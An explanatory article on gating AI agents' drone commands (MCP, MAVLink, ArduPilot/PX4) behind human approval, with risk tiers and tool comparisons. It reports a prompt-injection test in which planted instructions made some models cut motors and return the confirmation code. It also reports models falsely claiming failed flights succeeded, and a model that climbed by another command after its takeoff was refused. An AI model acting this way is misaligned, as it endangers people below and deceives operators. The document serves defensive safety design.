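# Human approval of high-consequence commands from AI agents to drones and other autonomous vehicles

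## How does an AI agent's decision become a drone's movement?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools. When an agent operates a drone or other vehicle, some of those tools can start motors, make an aircraft take off or send it along a route. Human approval is a safeguard that holds such high-consequence commands until a person has reviewed and allowed them.

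An autopilot is the software on a vehicle that keeps it stable and carries out high-level commands. The two dominant open-source autopilots for small aircraft, ArduPilot and PX4, both take commands through MAVLink, an open message protocol that dates from 2009. A person usually sends these commands from a ground station, which is software for controlling and monitoring a vehicle. The autopilot acts on the same messages when an AI agent sends them.

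Before 2025, researchers had already used language models to control drones, but each system connected one model to one kind of aircraft with custom code. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) points out that connecting N models to M aircraft this way takes N × M integrations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes most of this work. A developer describes a set of functions once, in machine-readable form, and a program called an MCP server makes them available. Any application that supports MCP can then offer those functions to whichever model it runs. In August 2026, Ramos Silva and Burke began the scored flights of DroneServer, an MCP server through which general-purpose models flew ArduPilot and PX4 aircraft. Their study is the largest on the subject so far.

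Connecting an AI agent to a drone no longer takes a research group. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, December 5, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude flying a small Ryze Tello around a room in search of a picture on the wall. The Tello accepts plain-text commands such as "forward 50" instead of MAVLink messages. Claude did not send these commands directly. It made tool calls, which Gorpynich's program could pass on or block. Each step took about nine seconds.

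### From the request to the motors

Suppose an operator types: survey the north field from 20 meters, take a picture at each point and come back.

The sentence goes first to a host application, which may be a chat program or a purpose-built control loop. The host adds descriptions of the available tools and sends everything to the language model. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains a function name and values for its arguments, such as "take off" and "20 meters". The drone can move only after the host reads this text and runs the named function on the MCP server. The host then adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message that the job is finished.

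The model therefore chooses the order of the steps and anything the operator didn't specify, such as the spacing of the survey points. It works only from the text of the conversation. The aircraft's position and battery level enter that text when the model calls a tool that returns telemetry, the measurements a vehicle sends to the ground. These readings can be out of date by the next turn. In the DroneServer flights, the median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model.

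The MCP server receives a function name and some numbers, translates them into MAVLink and sends them to the vehicle. It can also reject a call if its developers have built in checks. DroneServer compares every target with a geofence, a boundary that the vehicle is not allowed to cross. But Ramos Silva and Burke designed it to check each call using the arguments and the vehicle's state at that moment, without the operator's original instruction. Such a server can reject a waypoint outside the permitted area, but it can't detect that a waypoint inside the area is over the wrong field.

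At the end of the chain, the autopilot estimates where the aircraft is and corrects its orientation hundreds of times a second by changing motor speeds. It also runs failsafes, which are automatic responses to faults such as a lost link or a low battery. It has no record of the field, the request or the model.

### What a MAVLink command contains

Under MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a command is a number that identifies the action, with up to seven parameters. The message that carries it also names the target vehicle. ArduPilot's *Arming and Disarming* sets out the message that arms a vehicle, that is, enables its motors. For the survey drone it would look like this:

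| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | 1 | The vehicle (1 is the default number) |
| Target component | 0 | No particular component of the vehicle |
| Command | 400 | Arm or disarm |
| Confirmation | 0 | First transmission of this command |
| Parameter 1 | 1 | Arm (0 would disarm) |
| Parameter 2 | 0 | Respect the safety checks (21196 would force the change) |
| Parameters 3 to 7 | none | Not used |

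Commands that involve a place put latitude, longitude and altitude in the last three parameters. A separate field gives the frame of reference, which determines where the altitude is measured from. ArduPilot's *Copter Commands in Guided Mode* includes one message that sends the aircraft to 10 meters above its launch point and another, with a different frame, in which an altitude of 600 means 600 meters above sea level. A person who sees only "altitude 20" on a screen therefore cannot tell how high the aircraft will fly.

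Every MAVLink packet also contains an identification number for its sender. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics*, the sender sets this number itself, and ground stations normally use a high one such as 255. No field in the command records whether a person or an agent chose it. The second version of the protocol lets devices sign their messages, but a signature identifies only the key used, and an agent's software can hold a key as easily as a ground station can. MAVLink's founder, Lorenz Meier, has since drafted an extension to the protocol. The Dronecode Foundation's *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (May 2026) lists stronger assurances about authorization and identity among the things MAVLink was not originally designed to provide.

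### Why "accepted" does not mean "done"

The autopilot answers each command with an acknowledgement showing whether it has accepted the command, is carrying it out, or has rejected it for a stated reason. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender sends the command again, since messages can get lost.

MAVLink defines "accepted" to mean that the command is valid and the autopilot will attempt it. For most commands, the autopilot sends no further reply. For a few long-running ones, it reports progress as a percentage and then sends a final result, which, confusingly, is also "accepted" if the command succeeded. After an ordinary movement command, a program has to check the drone's position to know whether the drone has reached a survey point.

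This detail of the protocol caused failures when language models read the replies. DroneServer's movement tools returned "success" as soon as the autopilot had accepted a command, before the aircraft had moved. Models treated this as arrival and sent the next command. Ramos Silva and Burke found this pattern in 20 trials, making it their largest class of failure. It also contributed to false reports to the operator. The models reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes, and in 23 of those the server had returned a true message that read like completion. Ramos Silva and Burke propose two code changes, a timestamp on every telemetry reply and a function that waits for a set time. Until changes like these are in place, an operator who reads "field surveyed" has only the agent's report as evidence that the survey was done.

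### Arming, flight modes, missions and parameters

To start the survey, the agent has to take the aircraft through several states, each precisely defined in the autopilot.

The first step is arming the vehicle, which ArduPilot's *Arming the motors* describes as allowing the motors to start spinning. On ArduPilot's copters, the propellers begin to turn as soon as the vehicle is armed. PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration* distinguishes three states. A disarmed vehicle has no power to its motors, a pre-armed one can move less dangerous parts, such as wing flaps, while its propellers stay locked, and an armed one has full power. The pre-armed state is off by default, so a standard PX4 vehicle goes directly from disarmed to armed. It disarms itself if it has not taken off within ten seconds.

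Before arming, both autopilots check the vehicle's calibration, sensor data and configuration, and check for a GPS position if the flight mode needs one. ArduPilot's instructions also require people and hands to be clear of the propellers, but the autopilot doesn't check this, so someone at the site has to.

Takeoff is a separate command that specifies the height to climb to. Whether the autopilot obeys it depends on the flight mode, which determines how much of the flying the autopilot does and whose instructions it follows. In some modes, a pilot steers with sticks. MAVLink's *Offboard Control Interface* explains that ArduPilot's mode for control by another program is Guided mode, and PX4's is Offboard mode. ArduPilot's examples for copters follow a fixed order: switch to Guided mode, arm, take off to ten meters, then send targets. In Guided mode, the sender should repeat a velocity command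 every second, because the vehicle stops if it receives none for three seconds. A language model may need most of those three seconds for a single turn, so it would have little time to spare.

A survey would more likely fly as a mission, a stored list of waypoints and actions that the autopilot carries out by itself once started. MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* provides for navigation items (fly to this point), action items (change speed) and conditions (wait this long before the next item). To upload a mission, the sender states how many items there are, the vehicle requests them one at a time, and a final acknowledgement confirms that the vehicle has stored the new plan and discarded the old one. Uploading the plan does not move the aircraft. ArduPilot flies the stored plan in its Auto mode, and a single command can then start the flight through the whole grid of points with no further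 message from the agent. Geofences use the same upload procedure, so a program that can upload one may well be able to upload the other.

Parameters are settings stored on the autopilot. When an agent changes one, the vehicle usually doesn't move, but the change can affect what later commands do. One ArduPilot parameter skips the checks before arming; ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* advises against using it except for bench tests. A PX4 parameter makes the vehicle arm by itself after it boots.

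This also applies to vehicles other than aircraft. ArduPilot also controls wheeled rovers, boats and submarines, and PX4 runs on ground vehicles and submersibles. ArduPilot's *Rover Commands in Guided Mode* describes movement messages like those for copters. A rover must be armed before its motors will move it, but it needs no takeoff, so a single message can make an armed rover in Guided mode drive off.

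### Approval by a person and confirmation by software

Approval is a person's decision to let a specific command or plan go ahead. Confirmation is a repeated request, a flag or a code supplied by whatever issued the command, which may be the AI agent itself. The two are easy to confuse because software that requires confirmation appears to require a person's response.

The arming message in the table has room for two confirmations. The first is the confirmation field, which the sender fills in. MAVLink reserves the value 0 for the first transmission and higher values for confirming ones, with a command to kill the motors as its example. The second is the value 21196, which makes ArduPilot try to arm past its own checks, or disarm a vehicle that is still flying. Hardly any program would send that number by accident, but it is in the public documentation, so it protects only against slips.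 DroneServer is more careful. Before it cuts the motors, it sends the model a message that states the consequence and contains a random one-time code. The model must then repeat the request with that code, but no person sees the message.

This matters so much because of prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. To find the boundaries of the north field, the agent might open a file of notes or query a map service, and either could contain a hidden instruction to shut off the motors in flight. The operator's request and the planted line both reach the model as text, and the model may act on the wrong one. Ramos Silva and Burke tested this in simulation with an instruction to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 meters and erase the flight logs. Some models complied, and when the server sent them the confirmation code, they returned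 it and cut the motors. An agent that issues a command because of a planted instruction will also confirm it because of that instruction.

MAVLink's *Arm Authorization* describes an option that, when switched on, lets a drone arm only if an external entity authorizes it. The authorization expires after a stated number of seconds. The option exists to comply with a NASA traffic-management system for drones, and the authorizer, which can be a program, may check the weather or other data before it answers. The option provides human approval only if a person decides whether to authorize the drone.

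The operator's opening request also doesn't count as approval of what follows, because the agent chose the waypoints after the operator typed it. A standing permission doesn't count as approval of a specific command either. *MAVProxy MCP module*, a post by the developer davidbitton on ArduPilot's forum, presents a tool that lets agents read a vehicle's status at any time but keeps arming, takeoff and mode changes off until a user enables them. This is a sensible default, but once the user has enabled them, the agent can arm the aircraft on any later occasion without asking again. An approval gate holds back a specific command, including its target and height, until a person approves it.

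## How can commands be sorted into risk tiers?

If an approval gate held back every command, the survey operator would have to approve each battery reading and each photograph. Developers avoid this by sorting commands into risk tiers and handling all commands in a tier the same way. The software carries out and logs commands in the lowest tier, but waits for a person to approve those in the highest.

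The MAVLink protocol is little help in sorting commands by risk. Its common set defines 171 commands, and their numbers are unrelated to how dangerous they are. For example, AeroCoder's *MAV_CMD command reference* lists landing as number 21 and takeoff as number 22.

### What makes a command high-consequence

Reversibility matters most when sorting commands by risk. An operator can replace a waypoint by sending another one. But if the agent cuts the motors of a quadcopter at 20 meters, the aircraft hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance. In DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke classify cutting the motors as destructive, along with disarming in the air, erasing logs and writing a safety-relevant parameter. Erasing logs can't injure anyone, but it destroys the best record of what the aircraft did.

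Another criterion is whether a command starts motion or adds energy. A 2-kilogram drone flying at 5 meters per second, 20 meters up, has about 417 joules more than it had on the ground: 392 from its height (mass × g × height) and 25 from its speed (½ × mass × speed²). Takeoff supplies nearly all of that, so it deserves more scrutiny than a short sideways move at the same height. When its telemetry is out of date, DroneServer refuses commands that add energy or start motion but still accepts those that recover the vehicle. This criterion would fail badly on its own, because cutting the motors adds no energy but releases the energy the aircraft already has.

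Who or what a command puts at risk depends on the place as much as on the command. *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024), an early attempt to list the possible harms, tested models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, now long out of date, on more than 400 drone instructions. Its four categories of harm are still a useful checklist: threats to people, damage to objects such as cars, attacks on infrastructure such as transmission towers, and violations of US aviation rules. A flight into a no-fly zone near an airport belongs in the last category even if the drone touches nothing. A MAVLink waypoint has no field for who or what is there, so a gate also needs a map and a way to know where people are.

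The time left to intervene limits what a supervisor can do. An aircraft flying at 5 meters per second covers 20 meters in four seconds, and if the operator types "stop" to the agent, a slow model may take three of those seconds to complete a single turn. When a vehicle arms, someone with a hand beside a propeller has no time to react. A long mission leaves minutes to intervene if the operator is watching and has a stop control that doesn't depend on the agent.

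The last criterion is whether a command removes a protection. Switching off a geofence doesn't move the aircraft, and neither does lowering the battery level at which a failsafe brings it home, so a scheme based only on motion would let both changes through. The harm comes later, when the agent sends an ordinary movement command that the protection would have stopped.

### The SINT Protocol's four tiers

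SINT Protocol, an open-source project that checks commands from AI agents before they reach robots and other devices, has published a scheme with four tiers:

| Tier | What happens to the command | Examples from the project | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, observe | Runs automatically, with a log entry | Read sensor data, query a database | 30 days |
| T1, prepare | Runs automatically, with an audit record | Write a file, save a waypoint, stage a plan | 90 days |
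| T2, act | Waits for review | Move a robot, operate a gripper | 180 days |
| T3, commit | Waits for a person, or optionally for several | Execute a trade, enter a novel environment, take an irreversible action | 365 days |

T3 can require a quorum, in which a set number of approvers must agree. T2 and T3 requests go into the same approval queue, and in the project's example of an agent unlocking a front door, T2 means human approval. The important boundary is therefore between T1 and T2, because it determines whether a person sees the command. Moving a command from T2 to T3 changes only how many people may have to approve it and how long the record is kept.

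SINT's developers have written 15 tier rules for MAVLink drone commands. Arming is in T3, takeoff in T2 and camera commands in T0. Ranking arming above takeoff makes sense if arming is the step that makes all later motion possible. Otherwise the order is surprising, because an operator can reverse arming on the ground with one message, while takeoff puts a heavy object in the air. Whether each step needs its own approval is a separate question.

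The scheme handles stored plans less consistently. Saving a waypoint or staging a plan is in T1, so the command runs automatically. The later SINT Protocol README extends the tiers to smart homes and puts creating or modifying an automation in T3, with mandatory human review. Yet a home automation and a drone mission are both stored instructions that a machine carries out later on its own. An automation can run as soon as its trigger occurs, whereas a mission normally waits for a start command that the gate can hold back. That could justify the different tiers, but only if the start command does go through the gate and the person who approves it sees the whole plan.

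So far, SINT is a design with software tests. SINT Labs' preprint, *SINT Protocol* (2026), lists among its limitations that the design has not been validated on real robots and that operators are burdened when many commands need approval. Few people seem to have adopted the project early on. In April 2026, a month after the repository was created, Ecosyste.ms' *SINT Protocol* (2026) recorded one star and three forks.

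### Does the tier rise when people are near?

SINT's tiers are starting points, and four conditions can raise them. A sensor may detect a person in the workspace. The agent may have a low trust score or recent failures. The robot may be near a boundary or in an unstructured environment, or a detector may find that the action is unlike those already validated. For each condition, the SINT Protocol README gives the same effect, "+1 tier". Its formula, however, takes a maximum. In shorter notation:

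final tier = max(base tier, Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, Δ₄)

Each Δ is one condition's contribution: Δ₁ for people nearby, Δ₂ for the agent's trust score, Δ₃ for the surroundings and Δ₄ for novelty. A maximum picks the largest value in the list and doesn't add the values together.

Suppose an agent asks to move a drone near people. The base tier is T2, and the presence sensor is active. If "+1 tier" means that Δ₁ equals 1, the formula gives max(2, 1, 0, 0, 0) = 2, so the command stays in T2 and the sensor reading has no effect. If the software adds the values instead, the result is 2 + 1 = 3, and the command moves to T3.

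A person has to approve this command either way, but the effect is larger for commands in lower tiers. With every Δ equal to 0 or 1, the maximum can raise a command only from T0 to T1, and commands in both tiers run automatically. On this reading, none of the four conditions could trigger a request for human approval.

The formula can still work if each Δ stands for the already raised tier, so that Δ₁ is 3 for a T2 command near people. The table compares all three readings, with T3 as the ceiling:

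| Request | Base tier | Active conditions | Maximum, each Δ = 1 | Maximum of raised tiers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the drone's position | T0 | Person present, near a boundary | T1 | T1 | T2 |
| Save a waypoint | T1 | Person present | T1 | T2 | T2 |
| Save a waypoint | T1 | Person present, near a boundary | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| Move the drone | T2 | Person present | T2 | T3 | T3 |

The developers probably intend a real increase. Their roadmap includes a plug-in for 2027 that would move robot vacuums to T2 when someone is in the room. They also describe scoring each model's behavior and moving all of its later requests to the next tier if the score passes a threshold. Yet the formula and the "+1 tier" text still appear together in the later copy on the *SINT Protocol* page of Glama's MCP server directory. Anyone who adopts the scheme can test which reading the software follows by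 sending a T1 request with the presence sensor active.

Adding the values would mean, in the table's first row, that an agent needs approval to read the position of a drone close to both people and its boundary, exactly when the agent needs that information. Under the same conditions, the approval requirement could also delay a command to stop or turn back. DroneServer avoids this second problem by never blocking recovery commands, which are meant to make the situation safer.

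### Why the name of a command is not enough

ArduPilot uses the same command number, 400, to arm and disarm a vehicle. Disarming an aircraft on the ground stops its propellers and makes it safer to approach, but disarming it in flight makes it fall. Any single tier for command 400 would be either high enough to make an operator wait to shut down a landed drone or low enough to let an agent drop a flying one. The gate needs the command's first two parameters and the vehicle's state to tell these cases apart.

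Other MAVLink commands also do different things depending on a parameter. Command 193 pauses or resumes a mission. Command 208 can turn a parachute's automatic release off or on, or fire the parachute.

Some command names are misleading about risk. ROS's *File: mavros_msgs/CommandCode.msg*, the list of MAVLink commands in a widely used set of robotics software, includes a group whose names begin with "condition". One of them only delays the mission, but "condition change alt" makes the vehicle climb or descend to a target altitude while the mission waits. A developer who classed the whole group as harmless waiting would overlook a command that moves the vehicle.

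A tool can issue a command that its name doesn't mention. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes a system through which a language model controls several simulated ArduPilot drones. Each drone has a program, called a servient, that receives the model's requests and forwards commands to the drone. When the model requests takeoff, the servient puts the drone in Guided mode before it issues the takeoff command. An operator who approves "takeoff" has therefore also approved a change in whose instructions the drone follows. The servient needs that change to do its job, but the approval request should include it.

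The order of commands matters because a mission can contain its own takeoff. An agent can upload a plan that begins with a takeoff item, arm the vehicle and start the mission. The aircraft then takes off without a separate takeoff command, so a gate that checks only for that command won't stop it. The plan may also contain a delay, so the aircraft may move well after the approval. To classify a mission start command, the gate has to read the stored items and assign the command at least the tier of the most serious one.

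*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on authorizing robot actions, sorts the inputs to an authorization decision into the model's proposal, evidence about the current state, physical feasibility and operational constraints. A command's name and parameters cover only the proposal. Evidence about the state can be missing or outdated, in which case the gate can't distinguish a landed drone from a flying one. DroneServer's rule for stale telemetry is a reasonable way to handle this, but it depends on a correct list of recovery commands. Disarming can't simply go on that list, because it is a recovery command only when the drone is on the ground.

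### Families of messages to classify by effect

A designer who sorts only the 171 commands into tiers will miss several ways of controlling a vehicle. MAVLink has separate protocols for missions, parameters, manual control, control by another program and file transfer, and many of their messages are not numbered commands. It is safer to classify each message by what it does to the vehicle.

A mode change can have the same effect as many other commands. PX4 has flight modes for takeoff, landing, return and missions. Ground stations also use mode changes this way. In SPH Engineering's *Command execution specifics*, the command that starts a mission from its first waypoint puts the vehicle in its mission mode. Under MAVLink's definitions, an autopilot should ignore the "armed" flag in a mode change and arm only in response to the arming command. But once a vehicle is armed, switching it to a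 takeoff or mission mode can start a flight. The gate should therefore classify a mode change by what the new mode will do on that vehicle in its current state.

Changing mode may remove a protection. MAVLink's *Dialect: development*, a set of draft messages not yet meant for production use, includes one that sets temporary limits on speed and turning. The vehicle should keep these limits until it receives new ones or changes mode. An agent could therefore cancel a speed limit by switching modes, without sending a message about speed.

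According to *Mission Protocol*, a guide to this part of MAVLink, the procedure for uploading routes and geofences also handles safe points. On Parrot drones, the first safe point uploaded becomes the home position, according to *Live commands / events* on the company's developer forum. If an agent changes that point, a later command to return home will send the drone somewhere else, and the operator who gives the command may not know. The gate should therefore treat an upload of fences or safe points as a possible loss of protection, and compare the new version with the old.

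Parameter writes are hard to sort because they all use the same kind of message. A write that changes a camera setting and one that skips the checks before arming differ only in the parameter's name and value. It is safer to list the harmless parameters and hold all other writes for approval than to list the parameters that affect fences, failsafes, arming and speed, because a dangerous parameter missing from the second list could be changed without approval.

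Position and velocity targets are hard to approve one at a time. Velocity commands repeat every second in Guided mode, and nobody can usefully approve sixty messages a minute. A gate can require approval once, before the agent takes direct control, and then check every target against limits on area, height and speed. Manual control messages and direct servo commands belong in the same group. ArduPilot's developer documentation has a page on moving a servo, but the effect depends on the equipment. The servo might tilt a camera on one aircraft and release a package on another.

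Forced variants, such as arming with the value 21196, need their own entry because they have the same number as the ordinary command but are meant to override a refusal. The simplest treatment is to leave them out of the agent's tools and let a person use them from a ground station.

AI1SAD's *MAVLink Safety Boundaries* shows how easily a list can omit a whole family of commands. This small drone project only reads telemetry, and its rules forbid arming, takeoff, landing, waypoint changes, mode changes, offboard control and sending MAVLink command messages. They do not mention parameter writes, which use a different type of message. The omission matters little in a bridge with no control functions, but in an approval gate it would let an agent that can control the aircraft change its failsafes. Unlisted commands, including those that manufacturers add to MAVLink, should go in the top tier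 until someone has classified them.

MAVLink's developers have drafted a rough division of commands. Under the proposal, a vehicle would accept "state changing" commands only from ground stations that are in control, and only the main ground station could perform special operations such as manual control. This would restrict who can send commands without ranking the state-changing ones by danger, and an agent using the main ground station's identity could send them all.

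Device makers could also do part of the sorting. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) argues that safety information belongs in the formal description of a device's functions, and criticizes systems that leave this description unchanged and add safety checks in other code. The argument is strong for facts about the equipment, since a manufacturer, unlike the developer of a general-purpose gate, knows which servo releases the package. But a description written in advance can't specify whether the aircraft is flying or who is standing below it, so it can supply only a base tier, which the gate then has to adjust.

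### Sixteen commands worked through the criteria

The table below applies the five criteria to the survey quadcopter, with one operator at the site. The tiers are an illustration, not a published standard, and nobody has tested them in flight.

Recovery commands run immediately. Commands that have an irreversible physical effect or remove a check, limit or failsafe need separate approval, even if a person has approved the general plan. Other commands that start motion need approval, either individually or as part of a plan. Once a person has approved a movement, the agent can change it within fixed limits on area, height and speed. All other commands run automatically and leave a log entry.

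| Command and situation | Can anyone undo it? | Does it start motion or add energy? | Who is exposed? | Time to intervene | Does it remove a protection? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a telemetry message (512) | Nothing to undo | No | Nobody | Not needed | No | Automatic |
| Take pictures (2000) | Yes, by deleting them | No | People in view | Until someone shares them | No | Automatic |
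| Arm on the ground (400) | Yes | Yes, propellers turn | Anyone at the aircraft | None | No | Approval |
| Arm past the checks (400, forced) | Yes | Yes, propellers turn | Anyone at the aircraft | None | Yes | Separate approval |
| Disarm after landing (400) | Yes | No | Nobody | Not needed | No | Recovery |
| Disarm at 20 meters (400, forced) | No | Releases energy | Anyone below | Two seconds | Yes | Separate approval |
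| Test a motor (209) | Yes | Yes | Anyone at the aircraft | None | No | Approval |
| Take off to 20 meters (22) | Yes, by landing | Yes | People near the launch point | Seconds | No | Approval |
| Fly to another survey point (192) | Yes | Yes, slightly | People along the path | Seconds | No | Within limits |
| Start the stored mission (300) | Partly, by pausing it | Yes | People along the route | Seconds to minutes | Depends on its items | Approval |
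| Switch to Auto mode with a mission stored (176) | Partly, by changing mode | Yes | People along the route | Seconds to minutes | Depends on its items | Approval |
| Pause the mission (193) | Yes | No | Anyone below | Not needed | No | Recovery |
| Return to launch (20) | Yes | Yes | People along the path | Seconds | No | Recovery |
| Land (21) | Yes, until touchdown | No | Anyone below | Seconds | No | Recovery |
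| Switch off the geofence (207) | Yes, until the aircraft leaves | No | People outside the boundary | Until the next movement | Yes | Separate approval |
| Fire the parachute (208) | No | Ends controlled flight | Anyone below | None | No | Recovery if already falling, otherwise separate approval |

Context can change the tier of some commands. If people are standing under the path to the next survey point, or the aircraft would reach them before the operator could react, that movement should go from the "within limits" tier to the approval tier. If a stored mission contains an item that needs separate approval, starting the mission needs separate approval too. Recovery commands stay in the same tier because delay is usually the greater danger.

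That exemption is the weakest part of the scheme. Returning to launch starts a flight and often begins with a climb, so it would need approval under the energy criterion alone. It is exempt only because the launch point is presumably safe. An agent that can change the home position can therefore use the return command to fly the vehicle to a place it chooses without approval. Changes to home and safe points should need separate approval whenever returning home is exempt.

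Landing has a similar gap. Tang and colleagues included an instruction to take off, fly above a car and land. Each step is an ordinary command, and a gate would normally allow the landing at once, but together they may put the drone down on the car. A gate can reduce this risk by checking the ground below before a routine landing. It should skip that check when the battery is nearly empty or the aircraft is failing, because landing in a poor spot is usually better than falling.

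## Should arming, takeoff and mission start each wait for a person?

In the survey flight, arming, takeoff and mission start are all in the tier that needs approval. The operator could approve them one at a time or together as a plan. Existing tools differ, and some run all three without waiting for approval.

Two unrelated projects are named mavlink-mcp. The one by hieutachi, described in Glama's *mavlink-mcp*, rejects a request to arm or take off unless the agent sets a confirmation flag, and its instructions direct the agent to get a person's approval first. Starting a mission needs no flag. The one by deepak61296, described in PyPI's *mavlink-mcp*, marks every flight function as destructive so that the application running the model can prompt the user.

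*mavctl*, a command-line program on PyPI, requires a flag on every command that changes the vehicle's state, even landing, and offers no way to force arming. According to Glama's *ADOS MCP*, anything that moves an ADOS aircraft needs a confirmation, and flight also needs a signal that an operator is present. However, the documentation is inconsistent, since one passage requires both a typed confirmation and the signal, while another accepts either the signal or a signed confirmation.

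The least cautious example is a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a task. *ArduPilot Drone Control* (ClawHub, 2026), a security scanner's warning about the skill, reports that it bypasses the autopilot's checks to arm the aircraft and launches it to 5 meters without clear human confirmation.

| Tool | Arming | Takeoff | Mission start | Landing and return | Disarming or motor cut in flight |
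|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINT | Person approves (T3) | Review (T2) | No tier stated | No tier stated | Hardware emergency stop skips all checks |
| mavlink-mcp (hieutachi) | Flag | Flag | No flag | No flag | No flag; relies on the autopilot to refuse |
| mavlink-mcp (deepak61296) | User prompt | User prompt | No such function | User prompt | Always refused |
| mavctl | Flag | Flag | No such function | Flag | Flag and a "force" option |
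| DroneServer | Automatic checks | Automatic checks | Automatic checks | Never blocked | One-time code, sent to the model |
| ADOS MCP | Confirmation, operator check | Confirmation, operator check | No such function listed | Confirmation, operator check | Confirmation, operator check |
| ClawHub skill | None | None | Not described | Not described | Not described |

Even if all these flags and prompts reached a person, Hieutachi's tool and DroneServer could both still start a mission without confirmation. In a post on GitHub, SINT's developers group mission start with arming as a physically irreversible action that needs a person's sign-off, but they don't say which tier it belongs to.

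The three tools without a function for starting missions can still change the flight mode, which may start a mission that someone stored earlier.

### What a person can decide at each step

Arming is the last command that can be refused before anything moves, so refusing it does little harm. StarlingUAS's *Controlling an Ardupilot drone using MAVLINK over ROS*, a programming tutorial, warns developers not to start the motors unless they are sure nobody is working on the drone, for example fitting its battery. The tutorial's simulated drone arms as soon as it is ready, but for real flights the tutorial suggests getting the pilot's confirmation or leaving arming to the pilot.

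An arming command contains no destination, so a person who approves only that command can confirm only that the launch area is clear. Someone beside the aircraft can see this at a glance, but someone watching a screen far away may not be able to tell. Running the ADOS MCP server locally doesn't by itself give a user flight permissions because, according to its documentation on Glama, a user at the laptop may not be at the aircraft.

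Approval to arm goes out of date quickly, since anyone can walk up to the drone after it is given. MAVLink recommends a different procedure for authorizers that need a long time to decide, so that the drone doesn't arm at an unexpected moment. MAVSDK, a software library for MAVLink, lets an authorizer reject a request temporarily, for example while the operator is still fitting the battery.

If takeoff needs a separate approval, the operator has to give it before the autopilot disarms the drone. PX4 allows ten seconds between arming and takeoff, and the ArduPilot drone in StarlingUAS's tutorial also disarms itself within seconds. If the agent arms the drone before requesting approval to take off, the operator has to read and answer the request in that time, with the propellers already turning. With mavctl the operator has even less time, because the agent should wait for the vehicle to report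 that it is armed before requesting takeoff. If the operator is too slow, the motors stop and the agent has to arm the drone again.

The ClawHub skill instructs the agent to send its takeoff commands one after another without waiting. This may be because of the timer, but it gives a person no chance to decide. It would be better to get a single approval before arming, covering both arming and takeoff and including the takeoff height.

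A separate takeoff approval is useful even when the vehicle is already armed. On one of DroneServer's real aircraft, a model found the motors armed, but its takeoff request was refused. It then read the flight mode and climbed with a relative movement command instead. Ramos Silva and Burke present this as an example of what a model adds to a fixed script. But if only the takeoff command had required approval, the aircraft would still have left the ground without it. Any command that lifts an armed vehicle should require approval.

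A person can also perform the takeoff. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan had human pilots launch three aircraft and hand them over to AI agents at altitude. In two of the four test flights, the supervising agent declined to take control, possibly because of a discrepancy in the reported altitude, but each aircraft still had a pilot to fly it. This arrangement avoids the question of takeoff approval, but it needs a trained pilot for every aircraft.

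Mission start commits the aircraft to the whole route, even if nobody has reviewed it. In an example conversation on Glama, the user requests a short patrol at 20 meters and approves arming and takeoff, and the agent then sends the drone through three waypoints that it never showed the user. By default, hieutachi's tool keeps waypoints within 200 meters of home and no more than 50 meters high, but a circle with that radius covers about 12.6 hectares, which could include a road and several gardens. Starting a mission can also launch an armed vehicle, so the agent could get the drone airborne without setting the takeoff flag.

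A mission can also continue after whatever started it disconnects. Ramos Silva and Burke used a script with no model to start a 37.8-minute survey through DroneServer. The aircraft completed all 19 mission items even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. This is useful for a survey, but an aircraft on a bad route would also keep flying, so mission start deserves the most careful review of the three commands when the route is stored.

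### One approval for the plan or one for each command?

Suppose the agent plans a survey that photographs 16 points, spaced 30 meters apart in a square grid, starting 50 meters from the launch point. The route is about 640 meters long, including the return. At 5 meters per second, with three seconds per picture and time to climb and land, the flight takes about three and a half minutes.

If the operator has to approve each of the 16 movements and takes 15 seconds each time, the aircraft spends an extra four minutes hovering. That more than doubles the flight time and uses battery the aircraft may need to get home. If the operator instead approves the whole plan once, they can take those four minutes while the aircraft is still on the ground, where waiting uses no battery and puts nobody at risk.

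The operator can also see more in a whole plan than in a request for a single leg. Each leg of a route can look harmless, and a request to fly to point 9 wouldn't show that the full route crosses a public path eight times.

Approving each command, rather than only a plan in advance, lets the operator decide using current information. Someone may enter the field or the wind may rise after the operator approves a plan. Separate approvals would also give the operator a chance to catch an agent that sends the next movement command before the aircraft has arrived, which was a common failure in the DroneServer flights.

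Some instructions also require the agent to make decisions during flight. Ramos Silva and Burke tested models on an instruction to take off, hold position, roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction and then move one meter that way. An operator could approve all the possible directions before takeoff, but could not know which one the model would choose. That is acceptable for a one-meter move inside a netted cage. If an agent chose a destination during flight that was several hundred meters away, the operator should see it before the aircraft heads there.

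The need for separate approvals depends largely on whether software makes the agent keep to the approved plan. If the agent sends movement commands one by one, the plan may exist only as text in its conversation, and the next command can differ from it. A stored mission avoids this problem because the autopilot flies the items the operator reviewed. DroneServer can also take a complete flight plan in one call and supervise the flight, so an approval gate can show the operator a single, definite plan.

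When the whole route is known in advance, it is therefore better to have one approval on the ground that covers arming, takeoff and mission start for one specific version of the plan. A command outside that plan needs its own approval, unless it falls within limits on area, height and speed that the operator has already approved. If the agent is exploring and can't produce a route, it should request approval for each new area before the vehicle enters it. Approving every movement is best kept for flights with a few slow movements, such as an inspection close to a building.

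### Which changes need a new approval?

An approval should lapse if the agent changes the aircraft, the route, the height, the landing place or what happens at a waypoint. It should also lapse if someone changes the fence, the home position or a failsafe that the operator relied on when approving the plan. Just before mission start, a gate can check that the vehicle still has the plan the operator saw, either by using the MAVLink mission protocol's messages that report the current plan's state or by downloading the stored items.

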